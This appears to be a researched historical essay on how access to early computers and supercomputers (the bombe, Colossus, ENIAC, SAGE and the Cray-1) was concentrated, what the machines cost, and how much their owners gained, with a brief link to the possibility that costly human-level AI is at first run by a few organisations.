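# Who controlled early computers and supercomputers, and what it suggests about costly human-level AI

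## What did early computers cost, and who could use them?

From the 1940s to the 1990s, the fastest computers cost so much that a few governments, laboratories and firms held most of them. A supercomputer is a computer among the fastest of its day, so a machine loses the label as faster ones appear. Access was concentrated, meaning a few organisations decided who could use the machines and for what. Many of the early owners were military or intelligence agencies, which wanted them for codebreaking, artillery tables and air defense. Machines, designs and skills later spread from the first holders to everyone else, a process called diffusion.

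It is fairly easy to establish who held the machines, but harder to say how much they gained from having them when others did not. That gain varied a good deal from one machine to the next.

### Five machines

The bombe was an electromechanical machine that searched for the daily settings of Enigma, the cipher machine the German armed forces used to protect much of their radio traffic. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, working from Polish ideas, conceived it at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of Britain's codebreaking agency. The British Tabulating Machine Company made the British bombes, and the National Cash Register Company (NCR) of Dayton, Ohio, made a faster type for the US Navy.

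Colossus was a single-purpose electronic machine for attacking another German cipher, the Lorenz teleprinter cipher, which protected the army's highest-level messages. It read an intercepted message from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted how often the text agreed with an electronic imitation of the cipher's wheels. Randell (1980), in *The COLOSSUS*, called the machines programmable computers, relying on interviews and on photographs that the British government had released in 1975 after decades of silence. Priestley and Haigh (2019), in *Colossus*, later concluded that Colossus was not programmable.

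The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, for the US Army to compute firing tables, which gunners use to aim. Its operators could rewire the thirty-ton machine for other problems.

A SAGE computer, officially the AN/FSQ-7, was the IBM machine at the center of an air defense system called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. The system combined radar reports from across North America and helped Air Force crews direct interceptors and missiles.

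The Cray-1, a scientific supercomputer from 1976, was the first product of Seymour Cray's company, Cray Research. It was especially fast at applying the same operation to long lists of numbers.

### What they cost

The figures in today's money below follow consumer prices. They are rough, above all for wartime Britain.

| Machine | First in use | Cost then | Cost in today's money | Number built | Owner | Main use |
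|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bombe | 1940 | £7,500 each, after a £100,000 development budget | About £0.5 million each | About 200 | British government | Finding Enigma settings |
| US Navy bombe | 1943 | $45,000 each with development; later $36,000 | $0.7–0.9 million each | 121–132 | US Navy | Finding Enigma settings |
| Colossus | 1944 | No figure | No figure | 10 | British government | Finding Lorenz wheel settings |
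| ENIAC | 1945 | $400,000–487,000 | $7–8 million | 1 | US Army | Firing tables and other ballistics |
| SAGE computer | 1958 | $2.3 million (1953 plan) to $30 million | $28–340 million | 54–56 | US Air Force | Air defense |
| Whole SAGE system | 1958 | $8 billion to over $10 billion | $90–135 billion | 27 centers | US Air Force | Air defense |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | $7.9 million, or $8.9 million with disks | $43–48 million | More than 80, all models | Mostly research laboratories and government agencies | Scientific modelling |

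The £7,500 for a British bombe is a base price that the manufacturer quoted in December 1940. At that price, a dozen machines cost about as much as a year's wages for 225 codebreakers, according to Smith (2014) in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*. Each bombe also needed about ten operators and mechanics, who had to be paid, fed and housed. The best source for the American machines is the Navy's own postwar accounting. Meader's *Resume of the Dayton, Ohio Activity During World War II* divides $4.6 million, which includes development, maintenance and design changes, among 103 machines to get $45,000 each. Another 29 came at a fixed price of $36,000 each. That makes 132 machines in total, but *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) counts 121.

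ENIAC's cost rose in stages. The Army's first contract, in June 1943, committed $61,700 to six months of research and a report. Nine supplements then raised the total to $486,804.22, nearly eight times the original sum, according to *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961). Estimates when the machine was unveiled in 1946 put the cost at about $400,000.

Sources disagree most about the cost of SAGE. IBM gives 56 computers at $30 million each and a common estimate of $8 billion for the whole system, so the computers account for about a fifth of the total. The Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts the total above $10 billion. Planners had expected to spend far less. *Transition System for Air Defense* (1953), an early costing, allowed $12.2 million for the first center with two computers and $9.4 million for a center with one, buildings included. Equipment for the two designs differed by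 about $2.3 million, roughly what the planners thought a second computer would add. That figure and IBM's $30 million probably do not count the same things, so the thirteenfold gap should not be read as pure cost overrun. But the design did grow, from two computers only at the first center to a pair at every center. MITRE describes the second machine as a hot spare, ready to take over if the first failed, which means that about half of the most expensive computers in the world were on standby at any moment.

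The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado was Cray Research's first official customer. Its Cray-1 cost $7.9 million, plus nearly $1 million for disks, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*.

Price explains less than one might expect about why so few organizations controlled early computers. A bombe cost less than a million dollars in today's money, and plenty of wartime firms could have paid for one if anyone had been willing to sell it. All the Navy's contracts at Dayton came to about $9.5 million, or roughly half the price of a single SAGE computer after inflation. The Navy mainly needed command of industrial capacity. Its bombe drew on some 12,000 suppliers, and NCR's electrical research department grew from 17 people to 800 in under a year. Haigh and Priestley's history gives no build cost for Colossus, but it documents a February 1943 note on behalf of Britain's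 Chiefs of Staff that promised the engineers whatever staff and materials they needed for machines to attack the Lorenz cipher. In a war economy, that promise mattered more than a budget. Money became a serious barrier with SAGE and, to a lesser degree, the Cray-1.

### Four meanings of access

To say that someone "had access" to one of these machines can mean at least four things.

- Owning the machine. An owner sets the priorities and can turn everyone else away. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories surveyed American computers at the start of the 1960s, and BRL (1961) records that System Development Corporation, which wrote the SAGE programs, rented out no time on its SAGE computer. Several owners of a small commercial machine in the same survey, the ALWAC III-E, did rent to qualified outsiders.
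- Getting machine time, the hours of a shared computer's running that its owner allots to a user or a problem. Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, did not own ENIAC. Yet ENIAC in Action's *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* describes nuclear simulations for the laboratory on the Army's machine from April 1948. They used the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a result by simulating many random cases and counting the outcomes.
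- Knowing how to build one. In mid-1942 the US Army's codebreakers began a machine called the Freak, which combined electronic counters with paper tape much as Colossus later did. They abandoned it two years later because neither its counters nor its memory ever worked reliably.
- Having the skill to use it. System Development Corporation reported 500 programmers on its SAGE installation. When NCAR took delivery of its Cray-1 in 1977, the operating system was unfinished, and Cray's programmers spent the rest of the year there working on the software.

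One wartime machine shows that an organization can have some of these kinds of access and still lack others. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, built a huge bombe for the US Army under the codename Madame X, at a cost of a million dollars. The Army owned the machine, had all its hours, and had hired some of the best engineers in the country, but the machine accomplished little. Britain had refused to share its techniques against Enigma while Bell Labs was designing the machine, so the engineers were building for a method of attack they did not have. Britain also controlled the supply of intercepted messages, and access to data is arguably a fifth kind of access. The Navy's bombes came after the two countries had agreed to share Enigma secrets, and Haigh and Priestley judge them a success. The Navy also used a different contractor and a different design, so the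 comparison can't establish why the Army's machine failed, but the missing methods are the most likely reason.

### Four tests of an advantage

Sole possession of a machine can be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Four questions help to tell which.

A binding constraint is the one input whose shortage limits a project, so that more of anything else would not speed it up. A long queue for a computer is only weak evidence that computing was the binding constraint. By 1975 NCAR's previous machine, a Control Data 7600, had more work than it could handle, and NCAR calls the waiting time intolerable. This shows that scientists wanted more computing, but not that computing, rather than better theory or better measurements of the atmosphere, was what held their science back. The limit could also be the labor needed to set up the machine. ENIAC took 30 seconds to compute the path of a shell that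 flies for a minute, but its staff at first needed weeks to set up and check a new problem. The speed was very useful for a firing table, which required many similar paths, but users with a single unusual calculation would mostly have been waiting for people to plug in cables.

The size of a computer's advantage depends on what rivals would use instead. By Weik's figures, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the same shell path, which makes ENIAC 2,400 times as fast. But the Army already had a differential analyzer, an older machine that solved such equations with moving mechanical parts. It took 15 minutes, so ENIAC was only 30 times as fast. Engineers at Pennsylvania had already raised the analyzers' output at least tenfold by replacing an unreliable mechanical part with an electronic one and improving the way the machines read and plotted curves. A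 rival army with good analyzers and good engineers would have been behind, but by much less than the comparison with hand calculation implies.

Lead time is how long the first holder of a capability has it before rivals match it. A machine can stay secret long after that lead ends, because rivals can match the capability without ever seeing the original. Britain kept Colossus officially secret until 1975, but the US Army dedicated ENIAC, an electronic computer with much broader uses, about two years after Colossus did its first job. A lead also doesn't help if the machine arrives too late. The US Navy planned twenty copies of an electronic codebreaking machine called Amber, and the first came after the Allied victory. Delivery could be slow even with a finished design and a working factory. In 1961, BRL gave the delivery time for a SAGE computer as 16 months.

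Using a codebreaking advantage risks revealing or losing it. Each time a commander acts on a decrypted message, the enemy may guess where the information came from and change the cipher. Changes made for other reasons can do the same damage. Early in 1942, Germany added a fourth rotor to its naval Enigma machines, which multiplied the work of finding a setting by about fifty. The advantage from Colossus was even easier to lose, because its circuits matched the wheels of one German device. It had no further codebreaking use once Germany surrendered, and Bletchley Park kept two of the ten machines and stripped the rest for parts. By contrast, the owner of a firing table or a storm model can use it every day, and even publish it, without making it less accurate.

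Artificial intelligence has revived these questions. The first human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, may have a very high inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model. If so, only a few governments and companies may be able to run much of it at first.

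## Who controlled the wartime codebreaking machines, and what did they gain?

Until the summer of 1943 Britain had the only machines that could break German Enigma keys day after day, and it had the only Colossi throughout the war. Its government decided which ciphers to attack and which commanders could read the results. The United States got a full share of the Enigma work only once it was ready to build its own bombes. The owners' gains are much harder to measure, because the machines were one part of a very large operation and the best-known estimate of that operation's effect on the war involves a lot of guesswork.

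### How a bombe tested Enigma settings

When an Enigma operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, three rotors and a reflector, then back through the rotors and plugboard to light up a different letter. Army and air force operators used three rotors from a set of five, which could be chosen and ordered in 60 ways. Each of these had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. The plugboard swapped ten pairs of letters, which could be chosen in about 150 trillion ways. Everyone on a radio network used the same basic arrangement, called the key, for a day.

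Nobody could try every plugboard. The bombe got round the problem with a crib, which is a guess at some of the German text behind an intercepted message. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. A codebreaker slid the crib along the intercept. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so any alignment that put the same letter in the same place in both was wrong.
2. The codebreaker looked for loops. Suppose that A became B at the first place in the crib, B became C at the fourth, and C became A at the ninth.
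3. Operators wired up the bombe, which had many sets of drums that copied Enigma's rotors. Three sets stood at places one, four and nine, joined in the same loop.
4. At each rotor position, the circuit followed through an assumption about the plugboard. Say it swapped A with Q. If the rotors at place one turned Q into M, the plugboard had to swap B with M. If the rotors at place four turned M into D, it had to swap C with D. If the rotors at place nine turned D into T, it had to swap A with T. But A could have only one partner, so the assumption was false.
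5. The circuit tried all 26 possible partners for A almost at once. If they all failed, the drums moved on. If one survived, the machine stopped and an operator wrote down the position. As Chaisson describes, codebreakers then tried it on a separate checking device, and if plain text came out they had the day's key.

A single loop ruled out very little, because a false assumption had a 1 in 26 chance of surviving it by luck and there were 26 assumptions to try at every position. Each further loop cut the false stops by a factor of 26. A run through all 17,576 positions would give about 26 false stops with three loops and about one with four. Gordon Welchman added the diagonal board to the design, which used the fact that plugboard swaps work both ways (if A goes with M, M goes with A). This produced more contradictions from the same crib, so the codebreakers could use weaker cribs.

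Codebreaking with the bombes started from a crib, a good guess at the German text. Thomas Haigh points out in a 2017 column for Communications of the ACM that codebreakers were already using cribs by hand before they had any bombes. The machine sped up the search that followed the guess.

### How Colossus found wheel settings by counting

Tunny was Bletchley Park's name for the Lorenz cipher. A teleprinter represents each character as five bits. The Lorenz machine encrypted a message by adding two streams of bits to it, where adding two bits gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. One stream came from five "chi" wheels, which turned at every character, and the other came from five "psi" wheels, which sometimes stood still.

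Late in 1942 a young Bletchley Park researcher, Bill Tutte, saw how to exploit the pauses. Write Δ for the sum of each character and the next one, which records where the bits change. Then:

Δcipher = Δtext + Δchi + Δpsi

Whenever the psi wheels stood still, Δpsi was 0, so adding the right Δchi to Δcipher at those places left Δtext, which was far from random. In German, for example, E is often followed by I. E is (1,0,0,0,0) and I is (0,1,1,0,0), so their difference is (1,1,1,0,0). That difference made up 5.9 percent of the differences in Tutte's sample, compared with about 3.1 percent expected by chance. In each of the five most common differences, the first two bits are equal, so they add to 0.

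This gave the codebreakers a test that needed only counting. For each pair of starting positions of the first two chi wheels, they could strip the wheels' effect from the message and count how often the first two bits of the difference added to 0, then keep the pair with the highest count. The wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs to try.

Longer messages made the right pair easier to identify. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the right pair gives 0 at 54 percent of places. In a message of 10,000 characters, the right pair would score about 5,400 and a wrong pair about 5,000, give or take 50. The highest-scoring wrong pair would reach only about 5,160, so the right one would stand out clearly. In a message of 1,000 characters, the right pair would score about 540 and the highest-scoring wrong one about 550, so the scores would not be enough to identify the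 right pair.

Heath Robinson, the prototype that came before Colossus, read the message and the wheel patterns from two loops of paper tape at up to 2,000 characters a second. Colossus generated the wheel patterns electronically, so it needed only the message tape, which it read at 5,000 characters a second. At that speed, each pass through a 10,000-character message took 2 seconds.

| Machine | Passes needed | Time for the first two chi wheels |
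|---|---|---|
| Heath Robinson | 1,271 | 106 minutes |
| Colossus, one setting per pass | 1,271 | 42 minutes |
| Colossus 2, five settings per pass | 279 | 9.3 minutes |

Testing five settings per pass made the work 4.55 times faster. Priestley and Haigh explain that the first wheel's 41 positions do not divide evenly by five, so the machine needed nine passes to cover them, and the ninth tested only one new position. Repeating this for each of the second wheel's 31 positions took 279 passes. According to the wartime *General Report on Tunny*, which the Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust reproduces, the first Colossus could test only two settings of the first wheel at once, but every machine from Colossus 2 onward could test five.

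The bigger saving came from Tutte's mathematics. The five chi wheels together had 22 million possible settings, and Colossus would have needed about 510 days to try them all at 2 seconds each. Working on about two wheels at a time cut this to about 2,400 passes, which would take 80 minutes even if each pass tested only one setting.

In March 1944 the first Colossus was handling around 15 messages a day, against one for each working Heath Robinson. Its tape ran only two and a half times as fast, so tape speed doesn't account for most of the difference. Robinson operators also had to punch new tapes whenever the wheel patterns changed, cut their loops to exact lengths and keep two tapes in step, whereas Colossus operators moved pins and switches.

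Colossus found the chi settings but did not decrypt the messages itself. A separate group usually then worked out the psi and motor wheels by hand, in about an hour if things went well, and other machines produced the German text. Colossus could have done more of this work, but its time was scarce, so Bletchley Park kept it for the jobs that people found hardest.

### Who got bombe time

Turing reportedly said in 1940 that ten bombes would be enough to break Enigma and keep it broken. Britain ended up with about 200 and was short of them for most of the war. Germany kept adding keys, each of which changed at midnight. According to Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, at one point about fifty keys were in use simultaneously across the army, air force, navy, railways and secret service.

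Some keys took much more machine time to find than others. A bombe took about 20 minutes, including setup, to run through one rotor order, so searching all 60 orders for an army or air force key took up to 20 hours on one machine. The navy chose its three rotors from eight, which made 336 orders and a search of up to 112 hours. The U-boats' fourth rotor increased this fiftyfold, to some 5,600 hours. Even 200 bombes, far more than Britain had in 1942, would have taken up to 28 hours to find a key that was valid for one day.

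Bletchley Park reduced the load on its bombes in two ways. The first was Banburismus, a hand method devised by Turing that compared naval messages with one another and ruled out most rotor orders before a bombe ran. It took a lot of skilled labor, and the naval section dropped it in 1943 when bombes became plentiful. The second was to prioritize keys. According to a US Army unit history on the Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust site, Bletchley Park could spare bombe time only for operational keys in the early stages of the war, and had to abandon many promising attempts on others. Once staff had broken a key, they could read everything sent on it for the rest of the day as it arrived, so it made sense to start with the networks that carried orders for current fighting. Hinsley recalled that the highest-priority keys were usually broken by breakfast. *The History of Hut 6*, the official account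 of the section that handled army and air force Enigma, records a monthly total of 512 breaks around the winter of 1942–43, or about 17 a day.

Computing was plainly a binding constraint here, and more machine time led directly to more intelligence. The same unit history reports that when American bombes became available, Bletchley Park took up keys it had been sacrificing and tried less promising attacks on current ones.

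### How the US Navy got its own bombes

Bletchley Park could not read the U-boats' four-rotor key from February to December 1942, so Britain had no solutions to pass on while many of the U-boats were sinking ships off the American coast. Britain did share methods, and by that summer, Burke (2001) writes, it was giving the US Navy the details the Navy had requested about the bombe attack. British officials had been reluctant to go further, partly because they doubted that the Americans would use the information properly. *Hands across the Sea* says Britain gave way because American industry could make enough fast bombes for four-rotor Enigma and British industry could not.

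On September 3, 1942, Joseph Wenger of the Navy's codebreaking office proposed an American four-rotor bombe. Later that month Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, and his colleague Frank Birch went to Washington. The resulting terms are known as the Holden Agreement. The text, *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty*, is dated October 1, but the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in Cryptologic History" Calendar* (2023) gives October 2 as the signing date.

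Under the agreement, the two sides would exchange intercepts, cribs and recovered keys for German naval traffic, according to a chronology from the Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust. In practice, Hinsley recalled, one side would take the U-boat key for June 4 and the other the one for June 5, and they would swap results over a direct line. Britain made concessions on Japanese naval traffic. It proposed to disband a joint British-Australian unit and to stop codebreaking at Kilindini in Kenya, keeping only a unit there that would read messages with the help of other people's solutions.

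The blackout ended before the American bombes were ready. In late October 1942 British sailors recovered documents from a sinking submarine, U-559, and on December 13 Bletchley Park used a captured code for short weather reports to break the U-boat cipher again. The U-boats sent these reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, so ordinary bombes could manage the search. The first two American machines began tests in May 1943, the month the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic, and Bletchley Park received the first results on June 22. The American machines were in time to help with the summer campaign against U-boats at their refuelling points, and to free British bombes for army and air force keys.

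The US Army had a harder time getting full access to Enigma, and spent late 1942 and early 1943 pressing for both the methods and the decrypts. *The Army-British COMINT Agreements of 1943*, part of an American official history, calls this the "ENIGMA crisis" and dates the end of the British monopoly to the agreement of May 1943. Even after the agreements, some naval officials in each country believed that the other was still holding material back, according to NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021).

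### Why Colossus worked when similar machines failed

Archival research by Haigh and Priestley shows that Max Newman, the mathematician in charge of Bletchley Park's machine methods for Tunny, was already supporting the idea for Colossus in a note of March 1, 1943. Within two weeks he was predicting that the electronic machine would handle fifty messages a day, against six to eight for Heath Robinson. Both figures were too high, but they make it hard to believe that the machine surprised him. This account differs from the popular story, in which the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus against the wishes of Bletchley Park's managers and partly at his own expense.

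Flowers worked at the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill in London, where his own group had about fifty people before the project began and long experience of telephone switching. Dollis Hill built the tape reader for Heath Robinson, then redesigned that machine's logic and counting units for a larger batch. By the autumn of 1943 it had tried out three of the four main parts of Colossus, and Haigh and Priestley think the detailed design and construction took only about four months. Conscription had taken 8,500 of the Post Office's 42,000 engineers, but Bletchley Park's deputy director could invoke Churchill's name to get components because the Tunny work was backed by the Chiefs of Staff's promise.

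The first Colossus arrived on January 18, 1944, and did its first job on February 5. It then needed months of repairs and adjustment. Travis ordered eight more on May 1, a few days before the second arrived.

American teams with comparable technology did much worse. Besides the Freak and Amber, there was the US Army's Superscritcher, a machine for breaking Enigma that came too late to be useful. It had more than 3,500 vacuum tubes, over twice as many as the first Colossus. Haigh and Priestley attribute the difference to Colossus's telephone engineers, who were used to building equipment that ran unattended for years and worked closely with the machine's future users, the codebreakers. On this account, money and tubes were not enough without that experience and collaboration. The comparison covers only a handful of projects, but it fits the case of Madame X.

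### How much did codebreaking shorten the war?

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park during the war and later became the official historian of British intelligence. In a 1993 talk, he said that Ultra, the intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, shortened the war in Europe "by not less that [sic] two years and probably by four years". By the end of the talk, he had softened this to something like two years, perhaps three, possibly four. A British Academy memoir of Hinsley reports a lower figure of certainly one year and perhaps as many as two.

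Hinsley did not think that Ultra won the war. Britain got through 1940 and early 1941 with little help from it, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives apparently without it, and after December 1941 the combined strength of the Allies was bound to tell. The claim is about delay. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, gives the more careful version, which imagines the war without Ultra and proceeds in steps:

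- In the summer of 1942, Rommel would have taken Egypt. The British commander, Auchinleck, thought so at the time.
- Losing Egypt would have meant losing Malta too, and would have delayed the reopening of the Mediterranean from May 1943 to at least the summer of 1944. The Normandy landings would have had to wait.
- The Allies could instead have given up on the Mediterranean and gone straight for France. But they needed shipping. In the four months to June 1941, U-boats sank 282,000 tons a month. After Bletchley Park broke the naval key, convoys could steer around them, and the average fell to 120,000 tons for the rest of the year. Allowing for the growing number of U-boats, this saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.
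- Without that relief, and without Ultra's help in the second U-boat crisis of 1942–43, the landings might have slipped to 1946. Germany would by then have had finished coastal defenses, new types of submarine and jet aircraft.

If the Allies had landed in 1946 and taken a little over a year to reach Germany, the war would have ended in 1947, about two years later than it did. A four-year delay would require a much slower campaign after the landings, and Hinsley gives little argument for one.

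Probably the most damaging objection is the atomic bomb, which someone in the 1993 audience raised. The United States had usable bombs by August 1945. Hinsley replied that strict counterfactual history can't really take such things into account, but he admitted there would have been quite a high chance of their being used on Germany. If that had ended the war, Ultra shortened it by months rather than years. The Soviet army presents a similar problem. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley left open whether it would have defeated Germany while the western Allies waited. If it had, the war might have ended not much later, but with a very different map of Europe.

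The method is also biased because it removes Ultra but leaves most other decisions unchanged, when governments losing more ships would have responded. They might have moved long-range aircraft to the Atlantic sooner or taken escorts from the Pacific. Hinsley considers the Pacific option and thinks later German weapons would have cancelled the benefit, which is possible but hard to check. The evidence is also a problem, since a review in The Spectator (1984) described even the records open to the official historians as fragmentary.

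The 1941 convoy figures are the strongest evidence of Ultra's effect on the war. Hinsley attributes the convoys' success that year entirely to Ultra, at a time when Britain's other defenses against submarines were weak. In 1943 Ultra was one of several causes, along with better radar, direction finding, escort carriers and air cover. The claim that Ultra shortened the war by about a year seems defensible if one ignores the atomic bomb, but the claim of four years does not.

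### How much of this was due to the machines?

Hinsley's estimate covers all of Ultra, a good part of which was produced without bombes or Colossus. The clearest case is the defense of Egypt, where the decrypts that let British forces sink Rommel's supply ships came largely from an Italian machine cipher that Hinsley called a baby compared with Enigma. Bletchley Park broke it in June 1941 and was reading 4,000 messages a month by July 1942. Germany also had codebreaking successes without an equivalent of the bombe. From January to June 1942 it read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel considerably.

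Codebreakers first got into several systems through German mistakes. Mathematicians made the first wartime breaks into Enigma by hand, using the errors of careless air force operators. The break into Tunny came in August 1941, when an operator sent a long message twice on the same settings with small changes. This let John Tiltman recover the text, and Tutte then worked out the structure of a machine that nobody at Bletchley Park had seen. Captured material was just as important. Hinsley, who helped arrange captures at sea, said the codebreakers needed it before the bombes could break any Enigma key except the air force's.

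Bletchley Park's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944, and by early 1945 more than 10,000 people were working on British codebreaking. Most were women. They intercepted, registered, translated and indexed messages as well as running the machines.

The bombes let codebreakers solve many keys quickly. Hand methods could sometimes solve a key, but not dozens that all changed at midnight, and a week-old Enigma message was of little use. The bombes needed cribs to work, and using cribs without bombes was usually too slow, so the credit can't be meaningfully split between them by percentage. But Hinsley's argument depends mostly on the naval and army keys from mid-1941, and those could not have been read regularly without the bombes.

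Colossus has a weaker claim to have shortened the war. It began work in February 1944, so it played no part in the fighting in the Atlantic or North Africa. Bletchley Park was already reading Tunny by then. In April 1943 it decrypted a German assessment of Soviet forces near Kursk, reproduced in Copeland's illustrated history of Colossus, and from the end of May it regularly read the link between Berlin and the German command in Italy. Colossus probably mattered most in the spring of 1944. In March Bletchley Park broke the link to von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, which helped the Allies locate nearly all the German divisions there before the Normandy landings. At most two Colossi were working on the day of the landings. The other eight came later, and Hinsley judged that Ultra was never again as valuable after the summer of 1944. The later machines did keep Tunny readable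 after Germany began changing all the wheel patterns daily that summer, so their main contribution may have been to prevent a loss of intelligence.

### Keeping the secret

Britain had an immediate need to keep its codebreaking secret during the war, and it kept the secret for decades afterwards. Hinsley thought Germany could have secured its ciphers, though not easily, if it had become convinced they were unsafe. Britain therefore needed some other apparent explanation every time it used a decrypt.

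Before the British attacked a supply ship in the Mediterranean, one of their aircraft or submarines had to sight it and send a report that the enemy could intercept. The crew did not know they had been put in the right place on purpose. The Axis concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, but it had only 25 submarines and three reconnaissance aircraft. The procedure worked, but it used up scarce patrols and delayed attacks on some known targets.

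Steering convoys away from U-boats was harder to disguise, because the number of U-boats in the Atlantic rose while the number of convoys they saw fell. Britain encouraged a false explanation by coaching its airmen to say, if captured, that British radar could find submerged submarines from hundreds of miles away. The Germans held an inquiry, but their cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, and they blamed the radar.

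Secrecy also determined who received the intelligence and how quickly. Britain normally kept decryption at home, and Hinsley describes the decision to let Cairo decrypt one valuable key in July 1942 as a rare exception, made to save time. Britain gave the Soviet Union summaries, which it passed off as reports from high-ranking German officers by way of Switzerland. It knew from Enigma decrypts that Germany was reading Soviet ciphers, so anything it told Moscow might reach Berlin. Churchill wanted to send more, but the Ultra authorities resisted. Meanwhile, John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park, was sending Moscow the raw decrypts.

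Germany's ally Italy already had a safer system. Bletchley Park could not read the book ciphers that the Italian army, navy and air force introduced in the second half of 1940. These were slower to use than Enigma and would have been impractical for a fast-moving army, but no bombe or Colossus could break them. Italian officers warned the Germans more than once that the Allies seemed to be reading machine ciphers, and the Germans told them not to worry.

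## Who got time on ENIAC, and what did nuclear weapons designers learn from it?

ENIAC could do many kinds of job, so the US Army, which had paid for it to compute artillery firing tables, had to choose among users from quite different fields. The owners of a bombe or a Colossus, which did only one kind of job, just had to decide which enemy messages to attack first. ENIAC's first real problem was the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that would release energy by fusing light atoms as well as by splitting heavy ones. A team from Los Alamos began using the machine to study it in December 1945.

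### How Los Alamos got onto an Army machine

John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, connected Los Alamos with ENIAC. He advised both Los Alamos and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, which was to own the machine. Summerscales (2023) recounts in *Hitting the Jackpot* that von Neumann heard of ENIAC by chance in 1944, from a stranger at a railway station who was working on it. According to Fitzpatrick, in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, von Neumann arranged for the hydrogen bomb problem to run on ENIAC. The Los Alamos team took the machine over for several weeks before it was fully operational. The timing probably helped, because the end of the war had made firing tables less urgent and the Army got a severe test of the machine before formally accepting it in July 1946.

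Los Alamos needed other people's computers for years afterwards, because until 1952 it owned nothing more advanced than punched-card machines. When it wanted ENIAC again in 1948, von Neumann settled the terms informally with Colonel Simon and his staff at the Army laboratory, then asked the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, for an official request. He advised Bradbury to thank the Army for its courtesies and to stress "how extremely important the ENIAC is to your work", since this would help Simon politically. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* recounts that Bradbury sent the letter as advised. Even a nuclear weapons laboratory with one of the country's best-connected scientists on its side got its computer time partly as a favor.

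Los Alamos needed programmers to use its time on ENIAC, so in mid-1947 it hired Adele Goldstine and Klara von Neumann. Goldstine had written the most detailed guide to the machine. Klara, John von Neumann's wife, had no mathematical training beyond school, but she became the main programmer of the laboratory's simulations.

ENIAC's users also changed how it was programmed. Rewiring it for a new problem took weeks, and the number of sockets and switches on each unit limited how complicated a program could be. In *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope describe how von Neumann realized in spring 1947 that, with one fixed wiring, ENIAC could carry out numbered instructions that programmers would set on its banks of switches. Groups in Princeton, Philadelphia and Aberdeen worked out the details, and Nick Metropolis of Los Alamos finished the conversion in April 1948.

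The converted machine did 800 additions a second, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1950), down from 5,000 in the original design. Setup time had limited the machine more than arithmetic speed had. The newsletter considered the loss of speed worthwhile because new problems were easier to put on the machine and it spent more of its time doing useful work.

### Who else used it

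From 1949 to 1955, when ENIAC was running smoothly at Aberdeen, trajectories took about 20 percent of its time and the rest went to many other projects and visitors. In February 1949 it finished the University of Chicago's Project Chore, a computation done under an Army contract. Argonne, another nuclear laboratory, used it to simulate fission for power. In 1950 a group of meteorologists came to try forecasting weather by computer. Von Neumann was involved in that work too, and he called such trips "expeditions". Weik also lists cosmic rays, wind tunnel design and studies of random numbers, and recalls that nobody used electronic computers for commercial problems until about 1951.

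Los Alamos's share is harder to estimate, but the length of its visits gives some idea. It ran problems for ten days in the spring of 1948 and for two to three weeks that autumn, and it came back several times in 1949 and 1950. In the two and a half years to December 1950, ENIAC completed 37 problems, or one every three and a half weeks. This was more like how astronomers book a large telescope than how people later shared computers. U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) gives a total of 80,223 hours of operation, but this can't be used to work out shares because it is nearly every hour between the Army's acceptance of the machine and its retirement in October 1955, including months when it was disassembled.

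By late 1955, time on ENIAC was no longer scarce. The machine averaged 2.7 hours of chargeable work a week and sat idle for 82, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1956). Other computers at Aberdeen, which were faster and cheaper to run, had taken over the work.

### The Super calculation of 1945–46

The physicist Edward Teller had been promoting a hydrogen bomb design called the Super since 1942. It would work only if the heat of a fission bomb could ignite the fusion fuel and the burning would then spread through the rest of the fuel.

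The ENIAC team took up only the first. The fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with some tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily. The team tried to predict whether various starting temperatures and proportions of tritium would produce a self-sustaining reaction.

ENIAC could store twenty ten-digit numbers. Multiplication and division used some of that space, leaving at most sixteen places for intermediate results, according to the Army's history. This is why the calculation was one-dimensional, meaning that conditions could vary only along a single line. Recording the temperature at ten points on a line takes ten numbers, while a ten-by-ten grid takes 100 and a cube takes 1,000. The operators could punch numbers onto cards and feed them back in later, but that was far slower than the electronics. Even the one-dimensional version used 95 percent of the machine's control capacity,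 by Fitzpatrick's account.

The team also had to leave out some of the physics. J. Carson Mark, who led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos for many years, wrote an inside history of this work in 1954. The unclassified version, *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (Mark 1974), says that the calculation ignored several quite important effects, any one of which would have overloaded the machine. The results looked promising mainly because the team had left these effects out.

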